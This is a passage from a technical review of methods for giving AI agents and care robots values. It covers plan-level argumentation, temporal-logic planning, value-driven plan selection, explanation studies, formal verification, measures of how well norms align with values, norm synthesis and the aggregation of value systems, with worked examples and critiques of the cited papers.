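Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the model's weights after the experiments, so the model fits these societies' behaviour but does not yet predict it. They acknowledge that the profiles reflect "our opinions" of each society's values. With six adjustable weights and only four possible offers, a match is easy to obtain. The profiles also draw on the same descriptions of daily life that Henrich and colleagues used to interpret the offers, so they are not independent evidence. The profiles cover only proposers, but Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional differences in the behaviour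 of respondents, not proposers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that regions are too large and varied to reveal cultural differences.

For future work, they propose a fairer test that would measure people's values with a questionnaire and then compare the model's predictions with how the same people play. The questionnaire would also have to cover how likely proposers think each offer is to be accepted. Otherwise, the experiment could not distinguish an equal offer made out of generosity from one made out of a selfish fear of rejection.

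## Values across whole plans

Each player in the Ultimatum Game makes one decision, but a care robot usually needs several actions to reach its goal, and judging each action separately can mislead it. Suppose the robot is in the bathroom with the resident, who has fallen. The nurse has arrived, but the front door is locked.

| Step | Result | Mark for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the front door | The resident is alone | − |
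| Unlock the door | The nurse can come in | = |
| Lead the nurse to the bathroom | The nurse is with the resident | + |

The first step demotes safety, but the robot can't reach the third step without taking it. A robot that considered only the next state would stay in the bathroom. The threshold planner would also stay there if "resident alone" fell below its threshold.

The original argument scheme for the AATS has the same weakness, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking the Long View*, add reasons that refer to later states. An action can *ensure* that a proposition is always true from then on, or *prevent* it from ever being true. It can also *enable* the agent to make a proposition true on the next move, or *risk* one that is true now becoming false. An agent can look further ahead by applying these definitions repeatedly. For example, going to the front door enables the robot to enable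 the nurse's arrival.

Their example is a chess player who can force a draw immediately, or can instead make a safe move that takes more time but keeps the draw available and wins if the opponent makes a mistake. A player who looks only one step ahead sees the safe move as a waste of time, but one who looks two steps ahead sees a chance of winning with no risk of losing. Since the win depends on the opponent's mistake, "enable" here has to mean "make possible", although the formal definition requires the goal to be true in the next state.

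Atkinson and Bench-Capon also suggest that some reasons are stronger than others. For example, making a loss inevitable is worse than risking one. This could help when the arguments for and against an action concern the same value, as they do when the robot considers leaving the resident, because ranking the values can't settle such a conflict. Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave the idea to future work.

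### Arguing about plans

Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, construct arguments about whole plans. They use a *modal logic*, in which a formula can state what is true after an action. If p means that the robot is at the pharmacy, □α₁□α₆p means that p is true after the robot performs α₁ and then α₆. By their definition, a plan promotes a value if it reaches the goal and at least one of its steps promotes that value, and it demotes a value if it reaches the goal and at least one step demotes that value.

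In their example, a robot can take three routes to buy medicine for its user:

| Route | Actions | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the neighbour's garden | α₁, α₆ | – | Privacy |
| Along the path, then across the road away from the crosswalk | α₂, α₃ | Privacy | Safety |
| Along the path, over the crosswalk, then through water | α₂, α₄, α₅ | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

The robot ranks safety first, then keeping itself in good condition, then the neighbour's privacy. A program checks which values each route promotes or demotes and turns each result into an argument for or against that route. Arguments for different routes attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same route. As in value-based argumentation frameworks, an attack fails if the attacking argument's value ranks below that of the argument it attacks.

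The argument that the crosswalk route promotes safety defeats the objection that the robot will get wet. It also defeats the argument for crossing elsewhere, which is based only on privacy. Nothing defeats the safety argument, so the robot uses the crosswalk and walks through the water.

This method can choose a plan only if the plan promotes a value. Suppose one route has no effect on any value, while another promotes privacy but demotes safety. The safety objection defeats the only argument for the second route, and there is no argument for the first. The method therefore recommends neither route, so the user gets no medicine.

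The method also ignores the order of the steps and how many of them promote or demote a value. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a plan can both promote and demote the same value, as the plan for letting the nurse in does. The arguments for and against that plan have equal rank, so they defeat each other. This gives two accepted sets, one recommending the plan and the other containing only the objection. Any plan that reached the goal but promoted safety early and demoted it at the end would produce the same result.

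### Values as formulas about histories

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) represents each value as a formula that is true or false of a whole plan. The formulas are written in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A program works out the plan's *history*, the sequence of states and actions it produces, and checks each formula against it. The operator G means "at every point from now on", and F means "at some point", so G followed by "not" means "never". A shorter version of the paper gives the examples that humans must never be harmed and that the dog should eventually get a walk.

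Their main example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, which causes a delay, or it can sound an air horn. The horn annoys people, and near an operating theatre it is dangerous. Far from the theatre, the two plans compare as follows:

| Formula | In English | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| G¬dangerous | The robot never does anything dangerous | True | True |
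| G¬annoyed | The robot never annoys anyone | True | False |
| F destination | The robot eventually reaches its destination | True | True |
| F(destination ∧ ¬delayed) | It eventually gets there without a delay | False | True |

The program compares two plans level by level, starting with the most important formulas, until it finds a level where the plans satisfy different formulas. The plan that satisfies every formula the other does at that level, and at least one more, ranks higher. If each plan satisfies a formula at that level that the other violates, neither ranks higher.

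The last two formulas are the robot's goals, and the designer decides where to rank them. Grandi and colleagues call this position the robot's degree of morality. If the goals come last, the robot asks instead of using the horn, because the horn would annoy someone. For an urgent delivery, the designer can rank the goals above avoiding annoyance but below avoiding danger. The robot then uses the horn unless it is near the operating theatre. It can explain each choice by giving the formulas at the level that decided it.

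Comparing two plans this way is fast, but finding the best plan may not be. Deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Grandi and colleagues warn that a robot may often have to use a plan without being able to show that it is the best.

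Formulas about histories can distinguish plans that Luo and colleagues' arguments can't. In the example of the locked front door, "the resident is never alone" would rule out letting the nurse in. A designer could instead write G(resident alone → F nurse with resident), which means "whenever the resident is alone, the nurse is eventually with them". This formula lets the robot fetch the nurse but not abandon the resident.

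However, it treats an absence of two minutes like one of two hours. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their language is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. A deadline would help here. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) includes a sample formula that requires assistance within a set number of steps after the system detects a threat to life.

### When the route matters

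Suppose the robot needs the resident's consent to enter the bathroom. It could ask honestly or falsely claim that the nurse has ordered it to come in. If both lead to the same state, in which the resident has consented and the door is open, δ gives them the same marks because it depends only on the states before and after. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, raise this objection to their earlier model.

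The usual fix is to add a proposition such as "the robot has lied", but this would multiply the states if every action worth judging needed one. The hospital example already does this. Its histories include actions, but its formulas can refer only to states, so the model uses the propositions "annoyed", "delayed" and "dangerous" to record what the robot has done.

*Action-state semantics* gives actions the same status as states. A *state world* is a state at a particular time, and an *event world* is a joint action at a particular time. Each step goes from a state world through an event world to another state world. A modeller can attach a value to the action, the resulting state, or both. A lie can then demote honesty even if an honest request would have led to the same state.

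Bench-Capon and Atkinson apply this to someone waiting for a train with a novel and a student's thesis to read. Reading either leaves the person on the platform, but reading the novel promotes enjoyment and reading the thesis promotes duty. Going to the buffet promotes refreshment but takes longer and risks missing the train. In the earlier model, the states would have to record how much of each text the person had read, even though the enjoyment comes from the reading itself.

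The new semantics supports arguments that the original scheme could not express. An agent can justify an action for its own sake, such as reading the novel because it is enjoyable. It can also justify an action as necessary for a later goal. For example, someone in the buffet should return to the platform, even if returning promotes no value by itself. The same argument supports leaving the resident in order to unlock the front door.

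Bench-Capon and Atkinson test whether a possible future promotes a value by considering only its last step, so a lie earlier in the plan needs a separate objection. Luo and colleagues' marks don't have this problem because they attach to the starting state, the action and the result together, and count wherever they occur in the plan.

*Taking the Long View* offers a simpler solution, a second function that marks joint actions directly. But this mark doesn't depend on the state in which the agents act. If it were the only mark for danger, sounding the horn would be marked as just as dangerous in an empty corridor as outside the operating theatre.

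### Choosing the plan that closes the gap

People also care more about some values when they have neglected them. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) includes this effect in how an agent chooses between plans. Its agents are *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, programs that have beliefs about the world, goals to achieve (desires) and plans they have committed to (intentions). A programmer writes the possible plans in advance, and the agent selects among them as it runs.

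Each value has a target level and a current level, which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The programmer specifies how much each plan would raise or lower each level. The agent then chooses the plan that minimises the sum, over all values, of:

salience × (max(target − level, 0))²

Salience is how much the value matters for the current goal. Because the formula squares each gap, one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total. A level above its target counts as no gap.

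In Cranefield and colleagues' example, a robot has to provide a meal for an older person. It can get pizza from a local company or from an "evil" multinational, whose pizza is cheaper but less sustainable, or it can prepare a frozen meal or toast. The program adds up the effects of all the steps. For instance, eating pizza lowers health by 5, but walking to collect it raises health by 4. Walking requires good weather, which has a probability of 50%, so the expected change in health for local pizza is −5 + 0.5 × 4 = −3.

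Suppose every target is 100, all four values are equally salient, and the current levels are 20 for desire, 80 for health, 110 for wealth and 50 for sustainability. The gaps after each meal would be:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | 60 | 23 | 10 | 41.5 | 5,951 |
| Frozen meal | 70 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 6,225 |
| "Evil" pizza | 60 | 25 | 0 | 55 | 7,250 |
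| Toast | 75 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 7,425 |

Local pizza wins, mainly because the person's desire for a meal they like is far below its target. Cranefield and colleagues report the same choice for levels of 110, 50, 80 and 20, without saying which level belongs to which value. The table assigns them to reproduce that choice. If the levels followed the order the paper uses for its other figures (desire, health, wealth, sustainability), the formula would choose the frozen meal.

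The best meal depends on the priorities given to the values. The frozen meal is best when all four values are equally important after taking the gaps into account. The multinational's pizza is best when wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter, and toast is best when wealth overrides everything else.

Because the agent adds up the effects of a whole plan, it can accept an early loss for a later gain. If leaving the resident lowered safety by 5 and bringing the nurse raised it by 20, the net effect would be +15. But a plan that lowered safety by 90 and then raised it by 105 would have the same net effect, even though the resident might not survive the first part. A formula with "never" could rule out the second plan.

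Ignoring any surplus above the target also works better for meals than for duties. If honesty were 30 points above its target, a lie that lowered it by 20 would add nothing to the sum, so a robot that had been honest all week could lie without penalty.

### Explaining a choice with values

Cranefield and colleagues expected that values would make an agent's decisions easier to explain, but left a method for generating the explanations to future work. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed one in *Why Bad Coffee?*, published in full in 2021. They draw on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their actions with beliefs, desires and *valuings*, which express a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome.

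In the paper's example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a good machine in her office, which Jo can use if Ann is there. A shop sells very good coffee. To explain why Jo went to the shop, the program identifies the conditions that made this possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the reasons for preferring the shop to any options that remained. The explanation might be that Jo had money, Ann was out, and Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. It can also include plans that failed and steps that prepared for later ones.

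In the first study, 109 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, read this scenario with one of three outcomes and ranked five explanations for it. People preferred two explanations to the rest. One combined beliefs with a valuing, such as "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money". The other made a specific comparison, such as the coffee being better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Of these two, people in two of the three groups preferred the one with beliefs. A general statement that this was the best coffee available ranked last, except in the group where Jo went to the shop.

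Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, report a second study in which a phone assistant called SAM unexpectedly buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Participants, recruited through university lectures, emails and social media, ranked five explanations and rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each was. They preferred the explanation that combined beliefs and valuings.

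Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs raised the odds by 127%, and including desires raised them by 72%. Including a link between steps, such as buying a ticket in order to take the bus, reduced the odds by 69%. However, only the longest explanation included a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore don't yet recommend leaving links out.

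They also found a moderate correlation of 0.46 between trust in SAM and general trust in technology, among 74 people. They take this to mean that general trust influences trust in a particular system without determining it, so explanations could still help. But the correlation doesn't show that explanations increased anyone's trust. The studies provide better evidence about which explanations people like than about whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do or notice when it is wrong.

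### What a proof guarantees

*Formal verification* proves that a program meets a precise specification. It can therefore show that an agent will follow its values in every case in a model, whereas a good explanation of one decision doesn't show that the agent will follow them next time. One method, *model checking*, examines every possible run of a model of the program.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes the test. The aircraft's most important principle is not to harm people, followed by not harming animals, not damaging itself and not damaging property. It might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with power lines or in a field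 with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of these options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would use the road only if no empty field was available.

In another case, a robot had to stop a person from walking into danger, and it ranked its possible actions by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The checker covered every way two or three actions could compare under the laws. It found that the robot broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second law, which require it to protect people and obey orders. This proved that the program followed the ranking but, as Dennis and Fisher point out, not that the ranking matched what the people affected wanted.

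A proof also depends on how the model describes the world. Drechsler and Plump's program compares actions by ranked properties, such as protecting life and telling the truth, and reports a tie when these don't determine a choice. The actions it receives are already labeled for properties such as deception and manipulation. If a manipulative message isn't labeled as manipulative, the program can apply its ranking correctly and still choose that message.

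Dennis and Fisher describe an unexpected result from one of their own models. They programmed a smart home to follow the *principle of double effect*, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. In the home's model, having the lights on scored −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe scored 10. During a fire at night, people could leave only if the lights were on. Evacuating scored +9 in total, but the principle ruled it out because the lights were a bad consequence used as the means to a good one.

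Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have missed this problem when approving the model, so approval by the people affected is not enough. They recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the home always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. Such checks can catch this kind of error, but only if someone thinks of the right scenario.

The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards giving the negative score to the electricity used, as a separate result of having the lights on. The home could then evacuate people, because the lights would no longer be bad in themselves and the electricity use would not be what helps people escape. Both models describe the same house and fire, and a program could provably follow the principle in either.

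## Measuring whether a society's rules promote a value

Proving that a smart home follows a principle requires access to its program. A care home that uses robots from several manufacturers may not have that access, and it can't inspect the reasoning of its staff and visitors. But it can set rules for everyone in the building. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) argues for assessing norms because building values into an agent's reasoning requires complete access to its inner workings, which a platform's host lacks if other people develop the agents.

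Some norms make a forbidden action impossible, as when a system switches off a robot's cameras at the bathroom door. Others leave agents free to disobey but may penalise those who are caught. Both kinds can change what happens when agents act, so a designer can assess a norm by comparing the society with and without it.

### Averaging the changes

Sierra and colleagues give each pair of states a number from −1 to 1 for each agent and value. A positive number means that the agent prefers the second state to the first with respect to that value. Unlike the marks in the AATS, these numbers can show how strong the preference is. They should depend on properties relevant to the value, such as whether men and women earn the same. Value taxonomies are one way to identify those properties.

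A norm alters the transitions. Without taxes, being paid raises a worker's money from x to x + salary. With a 20% income tax, the same action leads to x + 0.8 × salary. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference change over every transition of every trajectory that is possible under the norm:

alignment = (sum of all preference changes) / (total number of transitions)

A positive alignment means the norm promotes the value on average. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's shows which is better aligned with the value. Alignment depends on a particular agent's preferences, so two agents can correctly assign different alignments to the same norm.

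Most societies have too many trajectories to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose averaging over a random sample of equal-length trajectories.

### A taxed Prisoner's Dilemma

They apply the measure to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two players, α and β. One tax takes a third of every gain. Another, the incremental tax, takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The players keep:

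| Choices | No tax | One-third tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 0 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

A state consists of the players' accumulated gains, x and y. One definition of equality uses the relative difference between them, |x − y| / max(x, y). The preference change is the relative difference before a round minus the relative difference after it. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round and α defects in the second:

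| Rule | Gains after round 1 | Gains after round 2 | Relative difference | Last preference change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 15, 6 | 9/15 | −0.6 |
| One-third tax | 4, 4 | 10, 4 | 6/10 | −0.6 |
| Incremental tax | 3, 3 | 7, 3 | 4/7 | about −0.57 |

The one-third tax narrows the gap from 9 to 6, but it shrinks the larger gain in the same proportion, so the relative difference stays the same. A proportional tax can't reduce the relative difference, whatever the players do, because none of the revenue goes back to them. If the government returned the 7 units of revenue to the players equally, they would have 13.5 and 7.5, and the relative difference would fall to 0.44.

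Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 trajectories of 10 rounds for each set-up. The players chose at random, except that in most set-ups one player always made the same choice. In all of those set-ups, the incremental tax ranked first by relative difference and the other two rules tied.

They also tried three other functions that α might use. This table gives α's score for the defection in the second round:

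| What the function measures | No tax or one-third tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in relative difference | −0.60 | −0.57 |
| α's relative gain × equality of the new state | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Half of α's relative gain minus half of β's | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| α's relative gain | 0.60 | 0.57 |

With the two middle functions, the three rules tied unless β always defected, in which case the incremental tax did better. With the last function, the ranking depended on how the players behaved. For example, when α always cooperated, no tax ranked first and the incremental tax ranked last.

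Sierra and colleagues describe people who use the middle functions as moderate supporters of equality. They say one of these functions represents a preference for higher personal gain only if equality is not lower. But its formula gives α a positive score for exploiting β, which makes the players less equal, so the function does not measure the preference they describe.

Two of the reported results are also puzzling. All four functions use ratios, so the one-third tax should not change any of them if gains start at zero. Yet the tax ranked below no tax when α always cooperated and cared only about personal gain. A small starting balance would explain this, and would also avoid dividing zero by zero in the first round, but the paper doesn't report the starting gains.

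The other puzzle is that all three rules tied when both players chose at random. The paper attributes this to random play leading to an egalitarian society. Players do come out equal on average, but one usually gets ahead in any single game. For the same choices, the incremental tax never leaves a larger relative difference than no tax, and often leaves a smaller one. If the players start out equal, the formula gives an alignment of about −0.028 without tax and −0.023 with the incremental tax. This gap is wider than when α always cooperates (−0.059 without tax and −0.056 with the incremental tax), where the paper does rank the incremental tax higher.

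### Only the first and last states count

When equality means a small relative difference, most of each trajectory cancels out. Let D₀ be the relative difference at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the relative difference after each round. The preference changes over l rounds add up to:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₗ₋₁ − Dₗ) = D₀ − Dₗ

Suppose that, in the untaxed game, β defects against α in the third round. β's gains rise from 6 to 15, while α's stay at 15. The resulting change of +0.6 cancels the earlier −0.6, so the total is 0, the same as if both players had always cooperated. If each round lasted a year, β would have been poorer than α for a year without any effect on the total.

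The same cancellation occurs whenever a preference is the difference between two states' scores, but it doesn't occur with the other three functions. For example, if α's gains rise from 3 to 6 and then to 9, the personal-gain function gives 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, but a single step from 3 to 9 gives 0.67.

A society that starts out equal can therefore never score above 0 for equality. Scores also move closer to 0 as the simulation gets longer. A final relative difference of 0.6 gives a score of −0.06 after 10 rounds and −0.006 after 100, so only scores from simulations of the same length are comparable.

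Montes and Sierra score each state from −1 to 1 for each value and define a norm's alignment as the expected score of the final state, rather than averaging over the states along the way. They mention that a designer could instead use the average or minimum score across all the states on the path. The minimum would reflect β's bad year, or a resident's long wait on the bathroom floor before help came.

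### Random play and equally likely trajectories

Sierra and colleagues assume that all transitions are equally likely, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The assumption is especially problematic for assessing norms, because norms work partly by changing what people choose to do. The incremental tax leaves players with 3 each whether they both cooperate or both defect, so it removes the reward for cooperating. If players responded by always defecting, their gains would be equal under all three rules, and every rule would score 0. The incremental tax did better only because the simulated players didn't react to it.

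In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) show another effect of the assumption. In their example, a car's situation can be safe, unsafe or an accident. Going from safe to unsafe lowers the score for safety by 0.2, and going from unsafe to an accident lowers it by 0.4. The norm "always drive slowly" has an alignment of 0, and "drive fast when safe" has an alignment of about −0.22.

Barez and Torr state that driving fast in an unsafe situation has a 0.6 probability of causing an accident, but their calculation treats all four possible trajectories as equally likely, so a probability of one in a million would give the same result. They suggest including probabilities in future versions and acknowledge that their measure has not been tested empirically.

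Their formula also averages the scores within each trajectory before averaging across trajectories, so short trajectories count as much as long ones. Suppose one trajectory has a single transition that scores −0.6 and another has nine that each score 0. The original formula gives −0.06, but theirs gives −0.3.

### Searching for better rules

A program can use a measure of alignment to search for norms that score well. Montes and Sierra simulate a society of 200 agents, 10 of whom try to evade tax. The agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100, and the program sorts them into five equal groups by wealth. Four norms, with 12 adjustable numbers in total, set each group's tax rate, each group's share of the common fund, the probability of catching evaders, and the fine.

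The search uses a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with random settings, then repeatedly simulates the society under each one and combines the most successful into new settings. The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality from 0 to 1. Fairness here means that evaders end up poor, and its score is twice the proportion of evaders in the poorest group, minus 1. If the Gini index is 0.3 and 7 of the 10 evaders are in the poorest group, both values score 0.4.

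To pursue both values at once, Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores and make the result negative if both are negative. This can penalise improvement in one value when the other has a negative score. If equality scores −0.5, raising fairness from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the combined score from −0.1 to −0.4, so the search would select the less fair society. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) keeps the values as separate objectives and optimises them simultaneously, whether or not they are compatible. It also covers groups of agents with different values.

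Montes and Sierra provide two ways to examine the norms that a search finds. The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, measures how much each norm contributes to the alignment of the whole set. *Compatibility* measures how well norms chosen for one value serve the other values.

### Choosing norms by ranking values

These simulations require a model of how people behave under each rule. Other researchers avoid needing such a model by starting from judgements about the actions that norms regulate. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) took as given which values each norm supports, and used a strict ranking of the values to score sets of norms. Its norms could support values but not demote them, so adding a norm always raised the score.

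*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) allows norms to demote values. For each value, someone rates from −1 to 1 how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between these ratings. A prohibition gets the negative of that score, and the decision-maker chooses what fraction of the obligation's score a permission gets.

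In their example, people walking down a street find garbage in their way. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4. Civility ranks above timeliness, and the method turns this ranking into weights of 2 and 1:

| Norm | Civility (weight 2) | Timeliness (weight 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up garbage in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
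| Must clean up all visible garbage | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick garbage aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A standard optimisation program then chooses the set of norms with the highest total, leaving out any that are incompatible or redundant. Here it can choose only one norm, and it chooses the one that requires people to clean up the garbage in their way.

This result depends on the weights as well as the ranking. If civility had a weight of 6, it would still rank above timeliness, but the obligation to clean up all visible garbage would win by 2 to 1.9. Serramia and colleagues accept that there is no universal way to turn a ranking into weights.

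They then apply the method to answers from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey, to decide whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and justified divorce. They assume that respondents who consider religion important rank it above permissiveness, and that the rest do the opposite. They take each group's average opinion as the judgement of its preferred value and weight it by the group's share of respondents. The method recommends that Sweden and the Czech Republic permit both practices and that Albania prohibit both.

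Dividing people by their values makes no real difference to this result, because weighting each group's average opinion by the group's size gives the average opinion of everyone. For adoption in Sweden, the score is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The method would therefore recommend the same laws if it ignored religion. In Albania, the score for "permissiveness" favours prohibition, because it is only the average opinion of the less religious respondents.

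The survey also included a question on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, which is different from whether the law should let them adopt. Serramia and colleagues call their approach "inherently utilitarian". It cannot protect a right against majority opinion unless someone excludes norms that violate the right from the candidates.

### Combining different value systems

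Choosing norms for a society requires some way of combining its members' preferences. Sierra and colleagues point out that the result can depend on whether a designer combines values or people first. Suppose two residents assess a rule about entering bathrooms:

| | Safety | Privacy | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Resident B | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

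A cautious designer might judge the rule by its worst score. Taking each resident's lower score and then averaging gives −0.4, so the rule looks harmful. Averaging the residents' scores for each value and then taking the lower average gives 0.2, so the rule looks beneficial. Using averages at both steps gives the same result in either order, but it also lets a gain in safety offset a loss of privacy in the final score.

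Earlier work on combining value systems computed a single consensus, with a setting that ranged from utilitarian to egalitarian. If three people give privacy an importance of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the utilitarian extreme minimises the total distance from their views, which gives 0.3. The egalitarian extreme minimises the largest distance, which gives 0.55.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows different groups to reach different agreements. Each person has a table that rates every option by every value, a weight for each value, and limits on how far they will compromise. The program links people whose value systems are close enough. It repeatedly moves each person's ratings and weights towards those of their neighbours, while pulling them back towards the person's original views. It cuts links between people whose value systems become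 too far apart and adds links between those whose systems become close enough. Each group that remains linked settles on a shared value system.

People resist changes more on values that matter to them. For instance, two friends each rate private car travel 3 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the group's rating rises to 4, the method subtracts 6.25 from the first friend's utility and about 2 from the second's.

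Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the value systems of 876 people who had evaluated energy policies for a Dutch municipality. It produced 45, 8, 3 and 1 groups as the limits were loosened. The researchers preferred the eight-group version, in which members were nearly as satisfied as with 45 groups. Making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first for one group and last for another. With data from 36 European countries, the method produced 11, 2 and 1 groups.

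The reported individual utilities are much higher than with a single consensus. Some of this improvement is automatic, because smaller groups require less compromise and a group of one requires none. The limits were also calculated from the distances between people's value systems, so the experiment doesn't show what anyone would accept.

The limits on how far people will move may not hold, because the program compares neighbours' current positions with each other, not with their original views. For example, if four people start with ratings of 0, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7, and each will move by at most 1, each is close enough to the next to form a link. All four could then settle at 1.35, which is more than 1 away from where the first and last people started.

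Several agreements work well if each group can have its own policy. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* similarly represents a society as several clusters, each with its own value system. But a care home with one shared corridor needs a single decision about whether to put a camera there, even if its residents form eight groups.

### When values and norms change

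The methods described so far treat people's values as fixed while a designer chooses the norms. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying how values and norms change together. A system of people, organisations and artificial agents is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its members' values align with its norms, so members can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time.

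A norm can be misaligned when it conflicts with some members' values, when most people ignore it, or when it outlasts its purpose, as a vaccination requirement does if it remains after a pandemic. An organisation can respond by revising the norm. Its members can also reflect on their values, which may change their priorities or make them aware of values they hadn't recognised.

Measuring whether a society's rules promote a value takes more than counting violations. People may comply because they agree with a norm or because they fear punishment, and current measures don't distinguish the two. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest also monitoring complaints, trust in institutions and whether people consider enforcement fair. They also want to identify tipping points, such as when a loss of confidence causes people to abandon a norm or when a successful norm permanently changes what people value. Norms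 need to change fast enough to stay relevant but slowly enough for people to coordinate.

Ajmeri and colleagues offer a research agenda with six open challenges, but not yet a tested measure. Equilibrium also isn't necessarily good. A care home could reach it by removing its cameras or by persuading residents to stop caring about privacy, and both would score the same on a measure of fit alone. Ajmeri and colleagues do say that reflection should not undermine autonomy and pluralism, and that some disobedience may be desirable.

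### Norms as limits, values as goals

An agent that has both norms and values also needs a way to use them together. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* sketches one. The norms define an acceptable region, which is the set of actions they allow in each state. Within that region, the agent chooses the action with the highest value:

choose the action a that maximises v(s, a), where a is acceptable in state s

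Suppose the care robot scores three actions: opening the door with its cameras on (0.9), opening it with its cameras off (0.6), and knocking (0.4). If a norm forbids cameras in bathrooms, the robot rules out the first action and opens the door with its cameras off. A gain in safety could outweigh the norm in a weighted sum, but it cannot here. The robot can also rank the remaining actions, which the threshold filter of Wyner and colleagues could not do.

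The designer still has to decide what happens when no norm mentions an action. A permissive default lets the robot do anything that isn't forbidden, while a restrictive default lets it do only what a norm explicitly permits or requires. A robot with the restrictive default might be unable to knock because nobody thought to permit it.

Norms can conflict so that no action is acceptable. One norm might require the robot to check on a silent resident while another forbids it to enter or use any sensor. The proposal is to use values to choose which norm to override, for example by setting a norm aside only if that prevents enough harm. The ban on cameras would then no longer be absolute, and whether it applied would depend on how the designer scored the harm.

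An agent can also use its values to judge norms. It sets a minimum for each value and checks whether the action a norm requires meets those minimums. The obligation is strongly acceptable if the action meets them all, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. An obligation whose required action meets nine of ten minimums would therefore get the same label as one whose action meets only one.

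## Learning what values mean from preferences and behaviour

All the methods so far need someone to write down what each value means, as a rule, a threshold or a score. People make mistakes, as in the fairness formula for uHelp, which rewards members who ask for more help than they offer. People also leave gaps, as when the doctors in Barcelona ranked justice first among their four principles but found no norms to define it.

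Someone who can't define privacy may still be able to say which of two evenings with the care robot respected it more. Learned approaches fit a model to such judgements or to what people do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the problem into learning a grounding for each value and learning how much each agent cares about each value. Someone still has to name the relevant values beforehand.

### One reward for each value

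In their 2026 framework, every value has its own reward function. Together, these functions form a *reward vector*, with one component per value. The alignment of a trajectory with a value v is the sum of that value's rewards along the way:

A_v(trajectory) = R_v(s₀, a₀) + R_v(s₁, a₁) + … + R_v(sₙ, aₙ)

An agent's value system is a set of weights, one for each value, none of them negative. Suppose the resident gives safety a weight of 0.6 and privacy a weight of 0.4:

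| Step | Safety | Privacy | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Open the door, cameras off | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.14 |
| Call the nurse | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.40 |

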